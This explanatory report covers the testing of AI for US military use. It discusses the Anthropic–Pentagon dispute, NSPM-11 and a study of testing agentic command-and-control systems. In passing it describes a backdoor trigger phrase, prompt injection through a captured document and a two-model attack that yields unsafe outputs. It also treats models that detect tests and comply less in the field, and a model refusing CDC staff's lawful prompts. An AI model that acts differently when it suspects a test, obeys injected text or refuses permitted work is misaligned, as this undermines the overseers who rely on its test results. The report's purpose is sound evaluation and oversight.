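Hegseth had used two laws, as Anthropic (2026) pointed out in its appeal brief, so two courts heard the dispute. On 27 August the district court in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its only remaining reason specific to Anthropic was that it could not "trust" the company to protect the integrity of its models.

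Trust here means confidence in a supplier's good faith rather than in the system, since an honest company can still sell an inaccurate model. The department can check some of its concerns. According to evidence that the government did not rebut, a deployed Claude model does not change and Anthropic cannot access it. Before approving each new version, the department and its cloud suppliers run security tests and compare the model's answers with human ones.

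But such tests cannot settle every doubt about a supplier. If a hostile company trained a model to misbehave only when a prompt contained a secret phrase, the model could still answer 2,995 ordinary questions perfectly. The government had no evidence that Anthropic had done this, but the concern is reasonable and applies to every supplier.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the department "had ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of new technology was part of the Secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Both cases were about the Secretary's powers and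 the company's rights, so neither court had to decide how reliably Claude would select targets.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably grant the request. The exclusion therefore appears to have remained in force in early December.

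#### The replacement models

On 1 May, the department increased the number of AI companies cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, according to Kane and Chaudhry. In September, Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved away from Claude and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He called it a mistake to have relied on a single model, whoever made it. That is a good reason to have several suppliers, since any of them could fall behind.

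Michael also said that Maven's users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. Neither preference nor speed shows which model makes fewer mistakes about targets, though both matter to a buyer. The department could find out by giving all three models the same past intelligence reports and counting the errors, and it may have done so in secret.

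### A limit on use is not a test result

Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons and the Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses both concern permission, and neither shows whether a model is reliable. Anthropic may well have been right about Claude's reliability, but the court's account of the company's evidence includes no task, error rate or threshold that an outsider could check. The account also mentions no government test that contradicted Anthropic.

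Even if the ban had been removed, a drone that used Claude to select its own targets would still have needed the senior review under Directive 3000.09, unless an exemption or waiver applied. Anthropic's terms already let a person approve targets that Claude has ranked, and a wrong ranking could lead to civilian deaths even with the ban in place.

The two sides could have tied the limit to evidence. Their contract might have read, "The department shall not use the model to select targets without human approval until the model attacks no civilian vehicle in 2,995 realistic trials run by testers independent of both parties." They might still have disagreed about the number of trials, and Anthropic might have refused on principle. But this contract would let the limit end when the model improves, and the supplier would have no say over individual operations.

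Refusals are harder to classify, because a model that declines a lawful request is also failing at its task. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had this problem in 2025, when a commercial version of Claude refused some of its staff's prompts until Anthropic and its partners changed the arrangement. Testers need to decide how to score these refusals. If a model answers 900 of 1,000 lawful requests and gets 890 right, 99% of its answers are correct, but it completes only 89% of the requests.

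### NSPM-11: "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable"

Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security, on 5 June, while the court cases were under way. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that forces depend on, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Inspectors can test much of this by checking whether the supplier has a password for the deployed model or a network connection to it.

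The memo also requires all AI that the agencies adopt to be "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and it defines each word. For the battalion's summary tool, testers could turn the definitions into these tests:

| Word | Definition, in brief | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | The tool mentions every bomb on 299 ordinary nights |
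| Robust | Maintains a level of performance in varied circumstances, even outside the intended ones | It mentions every bomb on 59 nights of badly translated or contradictory reports |
| Steerable | People can shape its "internal behavior" to pursue given objectives | It lists bombs first on all 59 nights when an officer tells it to |
| Controllable | People can monitor it and take corrective action | Staff notice a planted omission and stop the tool within ten minutes |

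The memo sets no level for any of the four terms it defines, so every number in the last column is invented. The Council on Foreign Relations nonetheless calls the memo's standard "precise", and the definitions are clearer than "objectivity". The definition of reliability correctly makes it depend on a requirement and on conditions. "Internal behavior" is also hard to test. Testers can see that the tool lists bombs first, but they can't easily see why, and it may stop doing so when the reports look different.

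Two of the qualities can also conflict. A tool that readily follows instructions might obey one that an enemy has hidden in a captured document, such as an instruction not to mention bombs on a certain road. Testers would therefore need to measure how often it obeys the officer and how often it ignores instructions in the reports, with a threshold for each.

#### Who writes and pays for the tests

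Kane and Chaudhry criticised the memo for not naming an office responsible for assurance or directing money to it. They are only partly right about responsibility, because the memo gave the Secretary of War, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI. Two White House officials review the methods before publication, and the memo allows for classified versions, so outsiders may never see some of them.

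Even with a method for measuring reliability, someone has to decide how much is enough for the battalion, and the memo does not assign that decision to anyone. The criticism about money is valid. The memo calls for an AI test range and research into the four qualities, but both are "subject to the availability of appropriations", so Congress has to fund them first.

According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the previous administration sent the most advanced models to a civilian standards body for voluntary testing, whereas the new memo moves testing into the national security agencies. These agencies know far more about military tasks than the civilian body does and can test on secret data. Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that the memo also dropped its predecessor's requirement for several layers of review before deployment.

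The memo limits exceptions for suppliers more strictly than the January strategy limits testing waivers. If an agency needs to keep a contractor that has repeatedly acted against the memo's policies, the exception can last no more than a year, and the head of the agency must report it to the White House in writing within 30 days. The Barrier Removal Board could adopt the same two rules for testing waivers.

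### A smaller operational test office

The memo gives no role to the operational test office. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to end its contractor support and shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size. He said an internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require.

The office kept its legal duties towards major programmes. With 46 people, it will probably do that work first and have little time for language models, which the law does not require it to test. The office also wrote the AI manual, so the cuts may have delayed the manual's extension to generative AI. The later request to cut the office's funding by two-thirds would, if approved, leave it even less able to help.

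The Director of the operational test office is independent of officials who have a reason to accept a weak test result. Hegseth could argue that other offices can test language models more quickly, since the CDAO has the technical knowledge and the services know the tasks. But the CDAO answers to one of those officials, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who set up the waiver board and receives monthly reports on how fast the department is deploying AI.

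### Thirteen AI purchases

Even a well-staffed test office needs a requirement to test against, and some AI buyers start without one. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 purchases by four federal agencies, including four purchases by the Department of Defense. The auditors read 44 contracts and agreements the agencies signed between September 2018 and February 2025. They chose the purchases for variety, so the results do not represent federal buying as a whole. The sample also ends before the Pentagon's language model agreements of July 2025.

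Companies sometimes offered AI to agencies that had not stated a specific need for it. An agency can discover useful technology this way, but if it sees a demonstration before setting a threshold, officials may adopt whatever the product achieved as the standard. The battalion could avoid this by deciding before a demonstration how many missed bomb reports it would accept, and writing that number down.

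Agencies also often buy AI as a continuing service instead of a finished product, so the company may replace the model after the agency has tested and accepted it. The contract therefore has to specify who tests the new version, who pays, and whether the agency can keep the old version until the new one passes.

GAO found that none of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from its AI purchases, including which testing terms to put in a contract. Officials said their agencies' policies did not require it, and all four agencies agreed to change those policies. For the Pentagon, which wants new models every month, the most useful record would list the task, the pass mark, the result and any serious mistakes that users found later. A battalion that wanted a summary tool could then reuse another battalion's test and check whether the tool that passed it had worked well in the field.

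## AI agents in command and control: evidence that expires

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools and a memory to carry out a series of steps towards a goal. Before recommending a convoy route, for example, an agent might search several databases, request drone pictures and consult its notes from the night before. This is harder to check than a one-page summary of patrol reports, which an officer can compare with the reports themselves. Testers have to judge the whole series of steps, and the agent may have changed by the time the Army relies on their results.

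### Agent Network

The Pentagon launched Agent Network on 25 June 2026. Its agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The department promised the agents would not select or strike targets autonomously. Its AI office, the CDAO, leads the project with the commands responsible for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra, are the main contractors.

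The Department of War's January strategy gave the project a wide scope, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". (A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it.) The CDAO wants to embed the agents in command systems such as Maven, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The office plans to build a common framework for agents, then deploy the first targeting agents within a year, according to CDAO's *Organization*.

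The launch announcement also promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding. It did not name the testers or define "rigorous". By early December, Agent Network appeared to have no public test plan, threshold or result, though the department may have secret ones.

Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO, had already told Congress in May that the campaign against Iran had settled whether military AI works. In Stanley (2026), *Written Statement for the Record*, he described the remaining question as "how it can be scaled". His evidence was that AI had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets and cut the time needed to coordinate targeting from weeks to hours. Those figures measure volume and speed, and he gave none for how often the AI was wrong.

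The models used with Maven have also changed. In September, Under Secretary Emil Michael said that all Maven work had moved away from Anthropic's Claude "months ago", according to Vincent. Any earlier test of Maven's accuracy with Claude therefore applies to a different combination of software. The department used to check new versions of Claude against human answers before approving them, so it may well have tested the replacements too, but it has published no results.

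### A study of 240 test practices

Engineers developed most current test methods for systems that do not choose their own steps. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard et al., August 2026) examines how much those methods can show about agents that help commanders direct their forces.

The researchers screened 26 documents on testing AI-enabled or autonomous systems, mostly from US, British and NATO organisations, and extracted 240 practices. They counted a practice only if the document made clear what testers examine, at which stage and against what criterion. They sorted the practices by eight subjects, such as robustness, security and teamwork with people, and by three stages: testing components, testing the assembled system and monitoring it in service.

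The researchers then identified the assumptions each method makes about the system. They kept an assumption only if a document stated it or it followed directly from the method's description, which left eight. They compared these with seven properties of agents, including persistent memory and the ability to delegate work, and recorded where a property undermined an assumption. They also interviewed about a dozen specialists chosen through personal contacts.

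The study is less statistical than the number 240 suggests. The researchers do not report how many practices depend on each assumption, or whether two people coding the same practice agreed. They tested no agents and inferred the problems from descriptions of agents and test methods. Secret programmes or experienced range staff may already have solved some of these problems. But the main argument doesn't depend on the count, because a method that assumes a system stays the same has a gap if the system changes, however many documents recommend it.

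### Eight assumptions in a command post

Richard and colleagues divided the eight assumptions into four groups:

| Group | What testers assume |
|---|---|
| Behaviour can be specified | The system's behaviour has known bounds, testers know what inputs it will receive, and its connections to other systems are fixed |
| Behaviour stays stable | Repeated trials sample the same process, results apply until someone changes the system, and its objective stays the same |
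| The whole can be inferred from its parts | A component behaves in the full system as it did in its own test |
| People can supervise | An operator understands the system and has the awareness, authority and time to stop it |

Suppose a brigade's command post uses an agent to recommend where units should go. Testers cannot try every move, so they group similar moves and test a sample from each group. One of the study's examples shows how this can fail. The agent proposes moving a maintenance unit between two support areas. It also proposes moving the unit that protects the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. Both proposals reassign one unit, so a tester might put them in the same group and test only the harmless one.

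The agent also chooses its own sources, which complicates experiments. If testers jam a radar to measure the effect on the agent's recommendations, the agent may consult a drone instead. The result then combines the effects of the jamming and the switch to the drone.

Stability can fail at a change of shift. For example, the night officer's agent may have no report of damage to a bridge and record the bridge as intact. The day officer inherits that note among dozens of real observations and cannot tell that nobody has checked the bridge. The agent then uses this guess to recommend routes. A rule that requires retesting after each update does not apply, because the software version has not changed.

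Agents that each produce a good plan can still fail together. For example, one agent might schedule fuel to arrive at 06:00 while another plans an attack for which the vehicles must leave at 04:00. Each plan passes its own test, and the conflict appears only when someone combines them. In an experiment the study cites, an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time by combining two models, each of which complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. The attacker combined the models deliberately, so the figures do not predict how often a command system would fail, but the experiment shows that separate safety tests can miss a large risk.

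Supervising the agent is hardest when the fighting is most intense. More units move, so the agent produces more recommendations, and the officer has less time to examine each one.

### Twenty steps at 99%

Suppose the agent takes 20 steps to recommend a convoy route, and each step succeeds 99% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance that all 20 succeed is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82.

The agent would therefore make at least one mistake in almost one task in five, even though every step met a 99% requirement. With 50 steps, its chance of completing a task without a mistake would be only 61%.

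To complete 95% of its 20-step tasks without a mistake, the agent would need to succeed on about 99.74% of steps. Demonstrating that rate at 95% confidence takes about 1,170 steps without an error. Demonstrating 95% success on whole tasks at the same confidence takes 59 tasks without an error, or 1,180 steps. Testing whole tasks takes only about 10 more steps, and it does not assume that the steps within a task are independent.

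The steps in a real task are not independent, partly because the same conditions affect all of them. Suppose the agent makes no mistakes on nine tasks out of ten, but enemy jamming during the tenth lowers the agent's success rate to 90% per step. The average is still 99% per step. About 91% of all tasks now succeed, which is more than the simple calculation gives, but only 12% of the jammed ones do. A commander who knew only the average would overestimate the agent most when the enemy was jamming.

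Mistakes also carry forward. If the agent picks the wrong bridge at step 3, it may carry out the next 17 steps correctly but for that wrong bridge. An agent can also notice a mistake and go back. If it corrected half of its mistakes in time, and the steps were otherwise independent, about 90% of tasks would succeed instead of 82%. A success rate for single steps doesn't measure how often mistakes carry forward or get corrected.

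#### Testing an agent that remembers

The 59 tasks also have to be independent. An agent that remembers the first task may do the second one differently, so 59 tasks in a row may provide much less evidence than 59 separate trials. Testers could erase its memory after each task, but then they would be testing an agent with an empty memory, while the brigade would use one with several weeks of notes.

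Richard and colleagues suggest running the same task repeatedly from the same starting memory to measure how much the results vary. Testers could make this more realistic by saving copies of the agent's memory after 1, 10 and 30 days of an exercise, and running a full set of trials from each copy. If the agent did worse after 30 days, the brigade would know to clear or check its memory sooner.

Testers can also change one remembered item at a time. If the agent chooses a different route after they delete its note about the bridge, the note affected its decision. The study cites research that used this kind of method, with a memory-free agent for comparison, to trace agents' habits to what they had stored.

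### Models that recognise tests

Testers normally assume that a system does not detect when it is being tested, which was a safe assumption for the minehunting vehicle. In 2026, AI developers and government testers reported that advanced language models often detected that they were, or might be, in a test. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, its test results are a biased sample of its behaviour in the field, though detection alone does not prove that its behaviour changes.

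Suppose an agent stays within its limits 99.9% of the time when it suspects a test and 95% of the time when it does not. In trials it suspects a test in nine tasks out of ten, so testers measure a compliance rate of 99.4%. In the field it suspects a test in one task out of ten, and its compliance rate falls to 95.5%, which means it breaks its limits more than seven times as often as it did in trials.

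A military exercise contains many clues that it is an exercise, such as invented country names, unusually tidy data and a scenario that begins at nine on a Monday. An agent with memory may also have notes from the last exercise. An agent might also mistake a real operation for an exercise and treat a risky recommendation as harmless.

Testers could compare the model's behavior on tasks where its written reasoning mentions a test with its behavior on tasks where it does not. A difference would be a clear warning, but finding none would be weaker evidence, because a model can suspect a test without writing that down. Testers would do better to reduce the clues that a task is a test. They could replay recorded data from real operations, or mix test cases into the agent's daily work and stop its answers to them from reaching any unit. Even then, the brigade would need to keep checking a sample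 of the agent's real work.

### Four narrower claims

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record does not support a broad claim such as "the agent is reliable". In their view, the weakest part is the argument that connects test results to such a claim, because an agent in the field may not behave as it did in the test. For some of the evidence, they also found no suitable test method. They think testers could support narrower claims once better methods mature. For the brigade's agent, those claims might be:

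| Kind of claim | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A bounded mission | The agent recommends supply routes inside the brigade's area, using five named databases | The enemy can create conditions that nobody listed |
| Correctness over the whole sequence | In at least 95% of tasks, every source is current, every step is permitted and the route is passable | Experts need a long time to check each step |
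| Enforceable limits | No movement order leaves the command post without an officer's approval code | Many important rules cannot be written as code |
| Measured variation | From the same starting information, at least 90% of runs recommend the same route | The agent may consistently recommend a bad route |

The idea of a bounded mission comes from self-driving cars, whose developers list the roads, speeds and weather in which a car may drive itself. Armies will find such a list harder to write because an enemy will try to push the system outside its limits, which nobody on an ordinary road is trying to do to a car.

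Judging the whole sequence catches an agent that reaches a good answer by a bad method. If the agent recommends a safe route after reading a three-day-old map, it was lucky, and next time the old map may not show a minefield. Testers could use another AI model to check the steps more cheaply. But the study cites research in which changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised AI judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. The study therefore recommends using such judges to find cases that people should examine, not for certification.

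Enforceable limits work like the X-62A's monitor, in that software can check them every time. Software can check for an approval code, for example, but it cannot calculate whether a route "supports the commander's intent", so that requirement cannot be enforced in the same way.

Measuring variation matters even when most recommendations are good, because two staffs who give the agent the same facts may receive different plans without knowing it. The study also cites a review of ten recent designs for coordinating several agents. In seven of them, the reported effect was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs, so a buyer who ran each design once could easily have picked a worse one.

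These claims still need thresholds. The researchers deliberately left those to the officials who approve a system for use, so the 95% and 90% in the table are invented.

### Approvals with an expiry date

Testers usually treat a result as valid until someone declares a change to the system. Because agents can change without one, Richard and colleagues argue that some of the evidence has to come from service and that the decision to field an agent has to be a continuing one. They recommend giving evidence defined expiry conditions and assigning the remaining risk to an owner. An approval for the brigade's agent might read:

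*The brigade may use the agent to recommend supply routes until 1 June. The approval ends sooner if anyone changes the model or adds a tool, a database or another agent. The brigade shall suspend the agent for review if, in any week, its recommendations differ from those of the approved copy in more than 10 of 100 cases. The operations officer owns the remaining risk and may suspend the agent at any time.*

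The "approved copy" is a frozen duplicate of the agent as testers certified it, with its original memory. Each week, staff would give the same 100 real cases to this copy and to the current agent. Comparing the current agent with last week's version instead would miss a slow change, as with the monthly software updates discussed under Directive 3000.09.

Testers have to measure ordinary variation before they can set the limit at ten. Suppose two identical copies of the agent disagree in 5% of cases. The weekly check would then raise a false alarm about 1% of the time, which means about a 26% chance of at least one false alarm in six months. If the true disagreement rate rose to 15%, the check would detect it in about nine weeks out of ten. A limit of six would catch smaller changes but would suspend a sound agent roughly every month or two.

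When the agent in use disagrees with its frozen copy, the agent may be right. For example, it may have learned about a new minefield that is missing from the copy's memory. Or it may have misunderstood what the commander wants. Either cause can produce the same change of route, so staff need records of what the agent read and did to replay the case and find the cause.

Adding an agent should end the approval even if that agent has passed its own tests. Richard and colleagues quote an earlier report's warning that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". The brigade's approval could permit some changes in advance, such as a new map format, without a full retest. US regulators already let medical device makers get a limited range of future changes approved this way.

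The brigade must also be able to correct what its agents remember. If intelligence officers discover that a report was an enemy deception, they can delete it from one agent's memory, but other agents may have copied it into their own summaries. Nobody can tell from a single answer whether the correction has reached every agent, so testers could plant a false report and then withdraw it. The acceptance criterion would be that no agent still relies on the report ten minutes later.

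#### Who owns the remaining risk

A named owner is useful only if that person can stop the agent and the brigade can work without it. The F-35 programme shows how it becomes harder to refuse a system as forces come to depend on it. The brigade would need to practise planning convoys by hand; otherwise, its operations officer would be reluctant to suspend the agent during a battle.

The number of agents is another obstacle. Stanley reported in May that GenAI.mil, the department's general-purpose AI platform, had deployed over 60,000 agents. Running 59 trials on each would take more than 3.5 million trials, and more would be needed whenever the evidence expired. Most of these agents probably do office work for which a user's own checks are enough, so the department could reserve formal approvals for agents whose mistakes might kill someone. It would first need a list of those agents. A defence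 official who was not working on Agent Network told Defense One that tracking how every agent performs was a major challenge (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, 2026).

Repeated testing also needs a permanent staff, which the shrinking operational test office may be unable to provide. The Pentagon asked to cut the office's budget line from $336.1 million in fiscal year 2026 to $112.4 million in 2027, according to the Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit R-1* (2026).

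Richard and colleagues do not specify how large a change in behaviour should trigger a retest, a return to an earlier version or withdrawal. Most of the methods they list are new, and nobody has validated them in command posts. An expiry date is the only condition the Pentagon could adopt immediately, because it requires no measurement. It is also the crudest, because approval would end on that date even for a sound agent and might last until then for a faulty one.

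### Testing the supervisor

The department's main assurance about Agent Network is that commanders will remain in charge of every decision, but Richard and colleagues did not assess this. They listed supervision among their eight assumptions but left its recovery to later research, because testing it requires experiments with people and a measured baseline for the agent. They wrote that until someone sets criteria for supervision, the commitment to human oversight rests on "the presence of an operator".

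Approval records would not fill this gap, because an officer who catches most of an agent's mistakes can have nearly the same approval rate as one who catches none. If an agent makes 1,000 recommendations and ten are wrong, an officer who catches eight of the mistakes approves 99.2% of the recommendations, while one who approves everything without reading it approves 100%.

The study cites research that helps explain why people miss such mistakes. More automation tends to improve routine performance, but people become less aware of the situation and recover less well when the automation fails. The machine's explanations do not always help, because a plausible one can make users rely on the machine too much.

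Speed makes the problem worse. The 13,000 targets struck in 38 days are an average of about one every four minutes, day and night. Many people shared that work, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on a target. The department would need to measure that time to judge whether its staff had enough.

Testers could plant 29 mistakes and require officers to catch them all, as suggested for Patriot crews, and repeat the test at different speeds. To keep officers from expecting the mistakes, testers might plant one in every 100 recommendations. At 60 recommendations an hour, the test would take about 48 hours, spread over several shifts and officers.

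If officers passed at 20 recommendations an hour but failed at 60, the brigade could limit the agent to 20 an hour per officer. This limit would be easy to enforce, but urgent recommendations might wait in an officer's queue. The brigade could assign more officers, or accept a slower agent and lose some of the speed the Pentagon wants from Agent Network.
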